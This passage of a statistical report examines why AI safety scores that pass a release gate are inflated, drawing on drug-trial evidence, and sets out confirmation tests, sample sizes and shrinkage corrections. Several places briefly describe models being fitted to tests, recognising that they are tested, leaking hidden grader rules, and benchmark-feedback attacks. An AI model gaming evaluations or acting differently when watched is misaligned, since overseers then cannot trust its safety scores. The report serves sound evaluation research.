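The treatment therefore failed on safety in eight of the 22 cases (36%). That share is not an estimate of how often promising treatments turn out to be unsafe, because FDA chose the cases from a larger pool to illustrate as many kinds of product and patient as possible. FDA states in the report that it is not an analysis of success rates.

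The report also does not try to establish why each result changed, but its descriptions suggest different causes.

| Product | Before phase III | In phase III | Likely reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib, for heart disease | Better cholesterol levels; sometimes small rises in blood pressure | Over 15,000 patients; 58% more likely to die than those on placebo | Phase II measured cholesterol, not heart attacks or deaths |
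| Semagacestat, for Alzheimer's disease | Lower blood levels of a suspect protein over 14 weeks | Over 1,500 patients in a trial planned for 18 months; at least double the risk of skin cancer | Longer follow-up and more patients |
| V710, a vaccine against staph infection | 206 dialysis patients; no serious harm attributed to the vaccine | Almost 8,000 surgery patients; more organ failure and death among vaccinated patients who became infected | Different patients, and many more of them |
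| Long-acting olanzapine, for schizophrenia | No new safety concerns | Delirium or deep sedation after 0.07% of injections | The harm was too rare for small trials to detect reliably |
| Factor VIIa, for bleeding in the brain | 399 patients; fewer deaths and better recovery | Nearly 850 patients; no clinical benefit and more blood clots | Luck is plausible for the lost benefit |

The olanzapine reaction affected about 1.2% of patients in the trials. If each patient in a 100-person trial faced that risk, there would be about a 30% chance that none of them had the reaction. A small test battery can miss a model's unsafe answers in the same way.

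Torcetrapib improved cholesterol in phase II and again in phase III, so the early measurement was repeatable, but it was not a good guide to whether patients would live longer. A larger phase II trial would therefore have done less to expose the drug's danger than if the early result had been due to chance. Similarly, a safety gate could accurately measure an AI model's refusals but miss the danger in what the model does with a user's files.

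Recording errors can also make a drug look better in early trials, and correcting for luck does not reveal them. In one phase III trial of the cancer drug figitumumab, 5% of patients who received it with chemotherapy died from treatment, compared with 1% on chemotherapy alone. Its maker, Pfizer, later found that staff had not confirmed tumour shrinkage in every patient counted as responding in phase II, and retracted the article. Part of the apparent early benefit had come from this error.

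### Sorafenib and the direction of the change

Severe side effects are sometimes less common in phase III than in phase II. Mattina, Carlisle and colleagues (2017), in *Inefficiencies and Patient Burdens in the Development of the Targeted Cancer Drug Sorafenib*, reviewed 203 published trials of sorafenib. When patients took the drug alone, the rate of severe side effects was 16.7% in phase II and 10.4% in phase III, a statistically significant difference. When they took it with other treatments, the rates did not differ significantly.

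This is a counterexample to the idea that safety results always get worse, but weak evidence about selection. The review compared four phase III trials of sorafenib alone with 56 phase II trials and did not match them by type of cancer. Researchers tried sorafenib in 26 types of cancer, and its approvals were for kidney, liver and thyroid cancer, so the patients in the two phases may have differed in how well they tolerated the drug.

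The way the review counted side effects may also have made drugs look more dangerous in phase II. Because trials reported safety so differently, the team recorded the most frequent severe side effect in each trial, along with any deaths from the drug. The highest of several noisy rates tends to be too high, especially in a small trial, which is another case of the winner's curse. Suppose a drug causes five kinds of severe side effect, each independently in 8% of patients. The observed rate of the most frequent one will average about 12.6% in trials of 50 patients and 9.6% in trials of 400.

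Another, more basic reason not to expect a large rise in side effects is that researchers continue a cancer drug mainly because tumours shrink or patients live longer, provided that the side effects are acceptable. This selects strongly for lucky results on benefit but only weakly on safety. A drug can therefore lose much of its apparent benefit in phase III while its side effects stay the same or look milder.

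### Harms found after approval

The FDA sometimes grants a cancer drug accelerated approval because it affects a marker of disease, such as tumour size, before anyone has shown that it helps patients live longer or feel better. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed all 52 new cancer drugs that the agency approved this way from 2011 to 2020.

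By April 2025, the FDA had taken safety action on 36 of the drugs (69%). Most actions were modest. The agency added new warnings or precautions for 33 drugs and boxed warnings, its most prominent kind, for six. Two drugs left the market for safety reasons. The median time from approval to the first action was 2.2 years.

The study counted new warnings but could not count drugs that proved safer than expected, so the total could only increase. It also had no comparison group of cancer drugs with ordinary approval. These figures therefore don't show that two-thirds of the drugs were more dangerous than their trials had indicated.

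The count also depends on how closely people look for harm. For 13 of the drugs, the studies that the FDA required to confirm the benefit also had to examine safety, and 12 of those drugs (92%) had a later safety action. The share was 62% among the other 39 drugs. The FDA may have asked for safety analyses where it already had concerns, but closer study probably also uncovered more harm. An AI developer that monitors its models closely may likewise report more incidents than one that monitors them less.

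Withdrawal is much rarer. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, found that 22 of the 528 new drugs approved in Canada from 1990 to 2009 (4.2%) had left the market by October 2013, nearly all for safety reasons. The share was almost the same for drugs approved in each five-year period. Lexchin cites withdrawal rates of 2.9% for the United States and 5.5% for the European Union, from studies of different years.

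The median time to withdrawal in Canada was 1,271 days, or about three and a half years, and half of the 22 withdrawn drugs had no serious safety warning beforehand. One drug, a synthetic form of the hormone calcitonin, was on the market for 21 years before it was withdrawn over a cancer risk. Lexchin points out that trials before approval tend to be short and involve relatively few, similar patients. Those limits would leave some harms undiscovered even if nobody had selected drugs based on trial results.

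Both studies show that serious harms can emerge years after a drug has passed every gate. But neither compares the rate of a particular side effect before and after approval, so neither measures regression to the mean.

### What carries over to AI models

The direction of the effect carries over to AI models, but the percentages do not. Adding 12.9 points to a model's failure rate, or assuming that its safety score is inflated by 26%, would be a mistake because the inflation depends on the gate and the candidates. A trial of 40 patients with a response rate around 35% has noise of 7.5 points, compared with about one point for the 475-prompt battery in the running example.

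An AI safety score is often best compared to a drug's benefit in phase II rather than its side effects, because companies mainly use benefit to decide which drugs to continue, just as a safety score decides whether a model passes a gate. The mild or even reversed change in sorafenib's side effects therefore offers little reassurance about models. The 3+3 rule is a closer parallel because it selects directly on harm, although most AI test batteries are far larger than its samples of up to six patients.

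The biggest difference is that a drug stays the same between phases, whereas developers often retrain a model between gates. Suppose a model scores a 3% failure rate at a gate when its true rate is 4%, and retraining then lowers the true rate to 3%. A second test on fresh prompts will give about 3%, so the first score will seem accurate. If retraining instead raises the true rate to 5%, the first score will seem about two points too low, when it was only one point too low. Only a retest of the same saved version is equivalent to a matched pair of drug trials.

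Comparable pairs of earlier and later test results may be scarce for AI models. Even in medicine, Zia and colleagues found an earlier phase II trial of an identical regimen for only 43 of 181 phase III trials. A reviewer estimating how much a developer's scores usually fall will probably have to discard many comparisons because the model, its safeguards or the test battery changed.

Phase III also enrols new patients, whereas a developer may reuse prompts from an earlier test, so some of the luck in the earlier score carries over to the later one. A model can also be fitted to a test or recognise that it is being tested, which has no equivalent in drug trials. A model's safety could therefore fall short of its score by more than the drug figures suggest.

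AI developers can retest candidates that failed a gate more easily than drug companies can, because retesting costs little and doesn't expose patients to a treatment that seems not to work. If the failed candidates improve on fresh prompts while the passing ones get worse, and nobody has retrained either group, the likely cause is luck in the first test. To make this comparison, the developer would have to keep the failed versions and their scores. Adda and colleagues could measure selection between drug phases only because a public registry includes trials of drugs that companies never took further.

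## Confirming a pass on tests that influenced no earlier decision

A held-out confirmation test is the closest equivalent to a phase III trial for an AI model. It retests the same saved version on prompts that influenced no earlier decision. It costs far less than a drug trial, but the developer has to prepare it before development starts, because after that almost any material may have affected the model.

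### The procedure

1. Before training begins, write or collect the confirmation prompts and lock them away from everyone who trains the model or chooses between versions.
2. When the model has passed its gates, freeze it together with the safeguards it will have at release. Any later change produces a different model, which the result may not describe.
3. Write down what counts as unsafe, who or what will grade the answers, the number of prompts, the pass mark, and what will happen if the model fails. Do this before anyone sees an answer.
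4. Run the test once and grade every answer, treating unclear ones by a rule from step 3.
5. Publish the result whether the model passed or failed, with the number of prompts and a range for the true failure rate.

Step 3 follows phase III trial practice. *Evaluation of Strategies for the Phase II to Phase III Progression* (Sanchez, 2014) lists a clearly defined treatment, a clearly defined outcome and a main analysis chosen in advance among the requirements of a reliable trial. If staff could choose the measure after seeing the answers, they could pick from several scores, and the winner's curse would affect the confirmation test too.

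For step 5, suppose a model gives 87 unsafe answers to 2,900 independent prompts. The developer would report a failure rate of 3.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4% to 3.7%. The interval would be wider if the prompts were related. Consistent methods in this area are "only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards institute. In separate work on 22 leading AI models, NIST found that generalised linear mixed models, which can treat the prompts as a sample from a larger population, often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

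### Why the new score is unbiased

A confirmation test has new prompts and runs that were not used to choose the model, so luck that helped the model pass the gate does not raise its confirmation score. That score is right on average for that kind of test, although any one model's score can still be too high or too low.

Statisticians analyse phase III on its own data for the same reason, and do not count the phase II patients towards its result.

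### How many prompts to set aside

The size depends on two rates. One is the limit, p₀, at which a model should almost never pass. The other is a lower rate, p₁, at which it usually should. The number of independent prompts is roughly

**n = [z₀√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₁√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²**

Here z₀ is 1.645 if a model at the limit may pass 5% of the time, and z₁ is 1.28 if a model at the lower rate should pass 90% of the time. This approximation is inaccurate for very rare failures, so the developer has to use exact counts for them. In every row of the table, a model exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

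| What a pass should establish | Prompts | Unsafe answers allowed | Chance that a safer model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate below 4% | 2,200 | 72 | 79% if its true rate is 3% |
| True rate below 4% | 2,900 | 98 | 89% if its true rate is 3% |
| True rate below 4% | 3,700 | 128 | 95% if its true rate is 3% |
| True rate below 0.1% | 3,000 | 0 | 22% if its true rate is 0.05% |
| True rate below 0.1% | 4,750 | 1 | 31% if its true rate is 0.05% |
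| True rate below 0.1% | 10,600 | 5 | 56% if its true rate is 0.05% |
| True rate below 0.1% | 17,000 | 10 | 76% if its true rate is 0.05% |

A model with a true rate of 3% would pass a 475-prompt battery held to the same 4% standard only about a quarter of the time. Comparing two models takes more prompts than comparing one model with a fixed limit, because both scores are noisy. To distinguish a model with a 3% rate from one with a 4% rate, with similar chances of error in the comparison, a developer would need about 5,800 prompts per model if each model took a separate set.

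Most models that are twice as safe as required would not pass the smallest test for the 0.1% limit. That test suits a developer who expects the true failure rate to be far below the limit, since a model that fails 0.01% of the time would pass it 74% of the time.

Developers should not use the gate score to choose the size of the confirmation test. Suppose a model scored 2.84% at the gate in the running example and the developer takes that as its true rate. The formula then gives about 2,100 prompts for a 90% chance of showing that the rate is below 4%. But if the true rate is 3.92%, the average for models that passed this gate, the chance with 2,100 prompts is about 7%.

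### What different kinds of fresh material can reveal

The easiest confirmation set to make is a random part of the original battery, sealed before development. It can reveal whether a model passed the gate by luck and, if the sealed items differ enough from the rest, whether it was fitted to particular items. When test writers have produced ten versions of each template, splitting the items at random puts versions of the same template in both parts, so the developer should assign whole templates to one part.

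*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses random splits to evaluate a choice among several configurations of a model. Its method, SIREN, freezes the shortlist and then repeatedly divides a separate pool of questions in two, using one part to set a weight for each configuration and the other to measure performance. It then averages the results and calculates a confidence interval. This estimates the performance of the whole selection rule rather than that of a single winner. In SIREN's main setting, configurations whose scores differ by a few points get almost equal weights, so a developer releasing one particular model would still need to test that model.

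Newly written prompts better reveal whether a model has been fitted to the original items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated an experiment on 89 coding tasks after altering their requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The altered tasks may also have been harder, so fitting may not explain all of either drop.

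| Confirmation material | Luck at the gate | Fitting to the items | Fitting to the kind of test | Recognising the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split, sealed early | Yes | Yes, if no templates overlap | No | No |
| Newly written prompts of the same kind | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| New kind of test | Yes, with comparison models | Yes, with comparison models | Yes, if different enough | Only if the model takes it for real use |
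| Outside team with its own prompts and graders | Yes | Yes | Often | Not by itself |

An outside team helps mainly because it does not share the developer's templates, graders or interest in a pass. It loses most of that advantage if it uses the developer's tests. NIST (2026) described a new programme that tests models on hidden data in a closed environment, to reduce the risk that test material ends up in training data. Participation is voluntary and the programme is starting with three image analysis tasks, so it is a model for outside confirmation of safety scores but does not yet provide it.

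### When the grader repeats its mistakes

Splitting the data does not help if the same systematic error affects both halves. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows this for policies that assign people to treatments or places. Analysts often use one half of their records to choose a policy and the other half to train a second model, which predicts how people would have fared under that policy. The paper simulates matching refugees to cities in a setting built so that no policy could beat random assignment. Evaluations based on predicted outcomes still gave estimated employment gains of around 60%.

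The chosen policy was the one that the first model's errors favoured, and the second model tended to make similar errors. Sample splitting does work when the evaluation uses directly measured outcomes.

An AI grader can create the same problem, since it only predicts whether a careful person would call an answer unsafe. Suppose ten candidate models each give unsafe answers 5% of the time, and the grader misses unsafe answers written in a cautious tone. For nine of the models, a fifth of the unsafe answers have that tone, so their measured failure rate is about 4%. For the tenth, three-fifths do, so its measured rate is about 2% and it is selected. Retesting it on fresh prompts with the same grader would give about 2% again. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related concern about alignment assessments that rely on very similar model judges.

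People can remedy this by checking a random sample of the answers the grader marked safe. In this example, 300 such answers would contain about nine unsafe ones. If people found none in 300, then by the rule of three, up to about 1% of the answers marked safe could still be unsafe.

### When the set leaks

A sealed test set loses its value once its items reach the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested for this in four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a benchmark question and let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark.

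The researchers then counted every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmark entries fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This adjustment is deliberately harsh, because the model might have solved some leaked items without seeing them beforehand. The check catches only exact copies, so a clean result does not prove that a test set is still secret.

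Grading rules can leak too. One task asked for a four-part harmony without specifying vocal ranges. When the researchers had Kimi K3.1 Pro list its instructions, its output included all four ranges that the hidden grader checked. When it was solving tasks normally, its output appeared to include hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

These were capability benchmarks, and many had been public for years. A private safety set should be harder to leak, but running it through an ordinary service still exposes it if the service's logs later become training data.

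### Pooling the gate with the confirmation

Pooling a model's gate score with its score on fresh prompts creates a larger test but brings back part of the inflation. In the running example, the 475-prompt gate score is 1.08 points too good on average. Pooling it with 475 fresh prompts makes the combined score 0.54 points too good. With 2,900 fresh prompts, the combined score is about 0.15 points too good, and pooling lowers the standard deviation of the noise only from 0.36 to 0.33 points.

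Drug regulators face this temptation with rare diseases, where a drug may have only one trial in each phase. *Combined assessment of early and late‐phase outcomes in orphan drug development* (Pateras, Nikolakopoulos and Roes, 2021) gives the example of migalastat, a drug for Fabry disease, which is inherited. The first trial had 67 patients and an inconclusive main result, but kidney function improved on the drug and declined on placebo. That finding helped prompt a second trial, with 52 patients, and regulators considered evidence from both when they approved the drug.

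The team shows that combining such trials afterwards overstates the benefit on average, whereas analysing phase III alone does not. The bias is larger when more of the patients come from phase II, the threshold for continuing is stricter, or the early and late outcomes are more closely correlated. Planners can avoid it by designing the two trials as one study from the start. Once the trials are done, analysts can subtract an estimate of the bias or give phase II less weight when it disagrees with phase III.

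### When the confirmation test decides the release

A confirmation test with a pass mark is another gate, so the scores that pass it are inflated too. Suppose the models that passed the first gate in the running example take the 2,900-prompt test and may give at most 98 unsafe answers to pass. About 27% of them pass, and their confirmation scores are about 0.19 points too good. If the limit is instead 5% unsafe answers, about 90% pass and their scores are only 0.03 points too good.

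A developer can remove even this by keeping a second sealed test set, running it after the release decision, and publishing the score whatever it is. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, recommend a similar extra set for scientists who want to publish how strong a finding is after confirming it.

### After a failed confirmation

If the model fails, the developer faces the dilemma that nostalgebraist raised about Claude Opus 4, because using the result to fix the model makes the test part of development. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 116 of 2,900 prompts, or 4%. If engineers then train it to refuse those 116 prompts, it could easily pass a rerun while still giving unsafe answers to 4% of new prompts.

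When a model fails a test set, the safest response is to let engineers learn from that set, then test the repaired model on a new set that nobody has seen. This requires writing several sets at the start or writing new ones over time.

Replacement sets prevent fitting to the test items, but each extra attempt gives the model another chance to pass by luck. The developer should therefore decide in advance how many attempts to allow and make each one harder to pass by luck. In the next table, a model at the 4% limit has at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing across all allowed attempts, and a model at 3% has about a 90% chance of passing each attempt.

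| Attempts allowed | Chance of a wrong pass on each | Prompts per attempt | Total with a new set each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 5,200 | 52,000 |

Nakkiran and Błasiok's Generic Holdout method avoids most of that writing. The developer can reuse one sealed set, but learns only whether each candidate passed and stops at the first pass. The overall chance of a wrong pass is then at most the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of a wrong pass on each attempt. Ten attempts would need a single set of about 5,200 prompts.

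This works because every candidate that fails gets the same one-word result. A developer could have produced the same series of candidates without the sealed set by assuming each one would fail and moving on to the next. The set therefore cannot influence development until a candidate passes.

The drawback is that engineers don't learn what to repair. They have to look for the fault with other prompts, and the sealed set stays useful only if they never see the model's answers to it. Nakkiran and Błasiok present the method as an alternative to preregistration, where scientists commit to a hypothesis before collecting data. The method suits model development because it lets people keep exploring and changing their minds.

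### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes Thresholdout, an algorithm that returns scores as well as warnings. For a safety test, the developer would have an open set that anyone can study and a sealed set that only a program can read.

1. The developer chooses how far the two sets may disagree, how much random noise to use, and a budget of disagreements. The program adds noise to the permitted gap.
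2. For each candidate, the program calculates the failure rate on both sets.
3. It adds fresh noise to the permitted gap. If the two rates differ by less than that, it returns the rate on the open set, so staff learn only that the sets roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the sealed-set rate with noise added, takes one from the budget, and draws new noise for the permitted gap.
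5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering and the developer needs a new sealed set.

The noise limits what anyone can infer about individual sealed prompts, so staff cannot gradually fit a model to them.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data, with 10,000 records in each of the training and holdout sets and 10,000 attributes per record. The labels were coin flips, so no predictor's true accuracy could exceed 50%. An analyst kept attributes that seemed to match the labels in both sets and combined 500 of them into one predictor. This predictor appeared to be over 63% accurate on an ordinary reused holdout set, but its reported accuracy stayed close to 50% with Thresholdout. When 20 attributes carried a weak signal, the analyst could still find a good predictor with Thresholdout.

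The algorithm is less suited to a safety gate with a low failure rate. The experiment allowed a gap of four percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish a 3% failure rate from a 4% one. A smaller gap requires far more data. The formula in the proof requires over 110 million prompts for 20 candidates, a budget of one disagreement, and answers within one percentage point at 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment than the proof requires and still avoided overfitting, so the formula probably greatly overstates the data needed. But a developer who uses looser settings loses the proof's guarantee.

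### How much reuse matters in practice

Developers often reuse test sets without any such protection. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) says that choosing training settings by test score is common practice, and that the damage depends on how strongly those settings affect the score.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, cite a study of over 100 machine learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary reuse of test sets. One explanation is that people respond mainly to clear improvements over the best result so far, which limits how much information about the test set influences their work.

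That protection weakens when a test reports several scores, as safety batteries usually do. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language model benchmarks by submitting random combinations of two models and building a final entry from the feedback. With a single overall score as feedback, the final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials. With separate scores for each task, this happened in 95.2% of trials. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions designed to exploit the feedback, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has this problem.

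Detailed feedback is riskier because it has more possible outcomes. A report that gives only pass or fail has two, while one that gives pass or fail in each of ten categories has 1,024. An argument in Dwork and colleagues implies that the guaranteed limit on the chance of a wrong pass at the next attempt can grow in proportion to the number of possible outcomes.

The reassuring evidence also mostly concerns rankings. When researchers collected fresh data for well-known image benchmarks, the models' rankings largely held, but their accuracy shifted. Such a shift may not matter to someone choosing the best model, but it could put a model over a 4% safety limit.

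## Shrinking a passing score towards the record of comparable models

A developer with no fresh prompts left, or an outsider who has only the gate score, can still correct a passing score for luck by shrinking it towards the average of comparable candidates. Shrinkage moves noisier scores further. It takes almost no effort, but it depends on having the right candidates to compare with.

### The weighted average

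Before a candidate takes the test, the best guess at its true failure rate is m, the average for candidates of its kind. That guess is typically wrong by about t, the standard deviation of the true rates. The measured rate is a second guess, typically wrong by about s, the standard deviation of the noise. The best way to average two independent guesses is to weight each by one over its variance, which gives:

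**shrunken estimate = w × measured rate + (1 − w) × m, where w = t²/(t² + s²)**

The weight w is the test's reliability. In the running example, w is 0.5 and m is 5%, so the average passing score of 2.84% becomes 3.92%, which equals the average true rate of the models that passed.

The formula doesn't contain the pass mark. A score of 3.5% becomes 4.25% and a score of 1.5% becomes 3.25%. Lower scores, which look luckier, get larger corrections, so the corrections are right on average for any pass mark. The method also works for two gates. In the running example, models that passed both gates averaged 2.69% on each. Averaging two scores halves the noise variance, which raises w to two-thirds and gives an estimate of 3.46%, which again matches the true average.

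The estimate for any one model is still uncertain, with a standard deviation of √(t²s²/(t² + s²)), or 0.71 points here. For a model that scored 2.84%, there is a 95% chance that the true rate is between about 2.5% and 5.3%, and only a 32% chance that it is below the 3.59% pass mark.

Shrinkage can also make a model look safer. Suppose lower scores are safer and the pass mark is 7.83%. The score of a model that narrowly passes with 7% shrinks to 6%, because most candidates do better than 7%. *Quantitative Decisions in Drug Development* (Chuang-Stein and Kirby, 2017) gives an example from a dental pain trial in which shrinkage can likewise improve a result. Planners expected a benefit of about 2.5 points if the drug worked at all. An observed benefit of 4 points shrinks to about 3.1, one of 2.44 stays the same, and smaller but still statistically significant benefits increase.

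### Estimating the average and the spread

Both m and t come from the first scores of all past candidates that took this kind of test, including those that failed. The average of these scores is m, and their variance minus s² is t², as before. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes because it is a Bayesian calculation whose prior (the assumed distribution of true rates) comes from data.

*Valuing Winners* uses the same subtraction and warns that the spread is hard to estimate from a few cases. The next table shows how far chance alone could move the weight in the running example, where the correct weight is 0.5 and the correct estimate is 3.92%. The table treats the average of 5% as known.

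| Past candidates | 95% range for the estimated weight | Resulting estimate for a score of 2.84% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 to 0.76 | 5.0% to 3.4% |
| 50 | 0.22 to 0.65 | 4.5% to 3.6% |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.59 | 4.2% to 3.7% |

With ten candidates, there is about a one-in-eight chance that the scores will vary less than the noise alone would suggest. The subtraction then gives zero or less, which is more sensibly read as a sign that the record is too short than as evidence that all the candidates are equally safe.

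Underestimating the noise makes the correction too small. Suppose the noise is actually 1.38 points because many of the prompts are alike, but the developer assumes the prompts are independent and uses 1 point. The developer would attribute the extra variation to real differences between candidates and correct the score of 2.84% to 3.6% instead of 4.3%.

### When only released models are on record

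Outsiders often see only the scores of models that passed, and those scores vary too little for the subtraction to work. In the running example, the subtraction gives a spread of zero, so every new score shrinks all the way to the passers' average of 2.84%. The correction would therefore make a model that scored 3.5% look safer, although its expected true rate is 4.25%.

A gate score has to shrink towards the average of all the models that took the gate, not just the released ones. Retesting the released models on fresh prompts gives the correct average for that group, 3.92%, but that average is the wrong target. Shrinking a gate score of 2.84% towards it, using the spread of the released models' true rates, gives about 3.5%.

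Three published facts are sometimes enough to recover that average, m. Suppose a developer discloses the pass mark (3.59%), the share of candidates that passed (16%) and the passers' average score (2.84%). If candidates' scores follow a bell curve, a 16% pass rate puts the pass mark about one standard deviation below the average of all candidates, and passers score on average 0.525 standard deviations below the pass mark. That gap is 0.75 percentage points, so the standard deviation, S, is about 1.43 points and m is about 5.0%.

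Evaluators can shrink a later confirmation score towards the model's post-gate estimate. If the model estimated at 3.92% then scores 3.5% on 2,900 fresh prompts, the combined estimate is 3.6%. This uses the gate score but avoids the inflation that simply pooling the two scores would bring back.

### Rare failures

For counts of rare failures, a beta distribution can replace the bell curve. It has two parameters, α and β, which work like α imaginary unsafe answers and β imaginary safe ones that the candidate brings to the test. After k unsafe answers to n prompts:

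**shrunken estimate = (α + k)/(α + β + n)**

The total α + β equals m(1 − m)/t² − 1, with rates written as fractions, and α is m times that total. In the earlier zero-failure example, true rates averaged 0.5% with a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points, so α is about 1 and β about 199. A model with no unsafe answers in 300 prompts then has an estimated rate of 1/500, or 0.2%.

The 95% upper limit under this prior is about 0.6%, compared with 1% by the rule of three. The record of past candidates raises the estimate from zero but lowers the upper limit, because it counts as another 200 prompts. A developer who quotes the 0.6% limit is relying on that record as well as the test.

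The spread matters more here than for common failures. All three priors in the next table have an average of 0.5%.

| How past candidates differed | α and β | Estimate after no failures in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Most almost never failed, a few failed often | 0.1 and 19.9 | 0.03% |
| Moderate differences | 1 and 199 | 0.2% |
| All close to 0.5% | 5 and 995 | 0.38% |

The clean result does little to show which row applies. To find out, the developer would have to look at how badly the failed candidates did, which is another reason to keep their scores.

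### Discounts used to plan phase III

Drug companies use phase II results to decide how many patients a phase III trial needs, and an inflated result leads them to recruit too few. *Discounting phase 2 results when planning phase 3 clinical trials* (Kirby, Burke and colleagues, 2012) considers inflation caused by selecting the drugs that did well and by having a more varied group of patients in phase III. Its rule of thumb, as Erdmann and colleagues describe it, is to multiply the phase II effect by 0.9 and by the expected ratio of the phase III effect to the phase II effect. Wang and colleagues had earlier proposed using a lower confidence limit, either one or about two standard errors below the estimate.

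Chuang-Stein and Kirby compare the rules in simulations. In the case below, phase II has 100 patients per group, and the true effect is 0.3 standard deviations in both phases. The company starts phase III if the phase II estimate, after any discount, exceeds 0.1.

| Estimate used | Phase III success chance the planners calculate | Chance given the true effect | Share of drugs that reach phase III |
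|---|---|---|---|
| Full phase II effect | 69% | 66% | 92% |
| 90% of it | 68% | 70% | 91% |
| One standard error lower | 66% | 78% | 66% |
| 1.96 standard errors lower | 64% | 85% | 28% |

Using the lower limits leads to larger trials that usually succeed, but it also stops many good drugs. Keeping 90% of the phase II estimate makes the planners' calculation roughly accurate in this case. The right share to keep was about 80% with 50 patients per group and 100% with 200 per group. When the true phase III effect was two-thirds of the phase II effect, the right share fell to between 50% and 60%.

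Erdmann and colleagues searched for the discount that would earn a company the most money on average. They tried 21 scenarios, combining seven levels of reward with three degrees of optimism about the drug. The best plan always included a discount, keeping 65–80% of the phase II effect. When they used lower confidence limits instead, the best limits were only about 0.1 to 0.8 standard errors below the estimate, a smaller discount than Wang's. These plans always earned less than keeping a percentage of the effect.

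In one middling scenario, the true hazard ratio averaged 0.76. Without a discount, the company planned phase III around an average of 0.68, which overstated the drug's benefit. Keeping 70% of the estimated effect brought this average to 0.75. The company then started phase III less often (62% of the time, down from 70%) and ran bigger trials, and the whole programme succeeded more often (56%, up from 52%). Expected profit rose from about $101 million to $117 million. These discounts are chosen to maximise profit rather than to give an unbiased estimate. In the most optimistic scenarios, the best discount cut the effect by more than the bias, because a larger trial was worth its cost.

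None of these percentages carries over to a safety gate. "Keeping 90%" of a low failure rate makes sense only as keeping 90% of the model's lead over the average candidate. In the running example that would give 3.06%, well below 3.92%, because only half of the lead is real. Adding one standard error gives 3.84%, which happens to be close. But that rule would still add a full point if the pass mark were 7.83%, where the average inflation is only 0.04 points.

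### Corrections that need no record

A developer with no past candidates can adjust the score using conditional maximum likelihood, which finds the true rate of unsafe answers that makes the observed count most likely, given that the model passed. The next table applies this method to the 475-prompt battery, where a model passes with at most 17 unsafe answers.

| Unsafe answers | Measured rate | Conditional estimate | Shrunken estimate |
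|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| 13 | 2.7% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| 15 | 3.2% | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| 16 | 3.4% | 6.2% | 4.2% |
| 17 | 3.6% | 100% | 4.3% |

The conditional method changes the estimate little when a model passes comfortably. Close to the pass mark, one more unsafe answer can move the estimate by several points, and a model that only just passes gets an estimated unsafe-answer rate of 100%. This is arithmetically correct because very unsafe models would almost never pass, but the few that did would nearly all have exactly 17 unsafe answers, the most allowed. Without a record of comparable models, the method can't account for how rare such models may be.

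Fresh data makes conditional estimates much less variable. *What inference for two-stage phase II trials?* (Porcher and Desseaux, 2012) compares estimators for cancer trials that continue to a second stage only if enough patients respond in the first. For trials that did continue, it recommends an estimator from Pepe and colleagues that is unbiased despite the selection.

Suppose a model gives 13 unsafe answers at the gate and 19 on a second battery of 475 fresh prompts. The Pepe estimator averages the second battery's failure rate over every way the 32 unsafe answers could have been split between the batteries with the model still passing the gate, weighting each split by its probability. This gives an estimate of 3.7%. Pooling the two batteries gives 3.4%, which is too low on average, and the second battery alone gives 4.0%, which is unbiased but noisier.

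Removing bias usually adds some noise. Porcher and Desseaux report that in earlier comparisons, bias-corrected estimates of the response rate had much less bias than the raw rate but a slightly larger average squared error. They also mention averaging the raw and conditional estimates. This average has slightly more bias than the conditional estimate and slightly less squared error, but no clear overall advantage.

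With many candidates, simulation is another option. *On Estimating Many Means, Selection Bias, and the Bootstrap* (2013) treats the measured values as true, simulates new scores from them, measures how inflated the selected ones are, and subtracts that amount. Empirical Bayes did slightly better where it was practical, but simulation also works where empirical Bayes is too difficult.

### Whether a Bayesian estimate needs a correction for selection

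In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that a Bayesian estimate already takes the observed score into account, so it stays the same whether someone chose the candidate in advance or because of its good score. Many of his colleagues found this disturbing, and other statisticians generally hold that selection must change the analysis.

Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, tested this with simulated drug screening. Each of 1,000 runs had ten drugs, with a variance of 1 in their true effects and a noise variance of 4 in their measurements. Senn picked a drug at random in half of the runs and the drug with the highest measurement in the other half. In theory, each extra point of measured effect should predict 0.2 points of true effect. The simulated figures were 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners, so a given measurement predicted about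 the same true effect in both groups.

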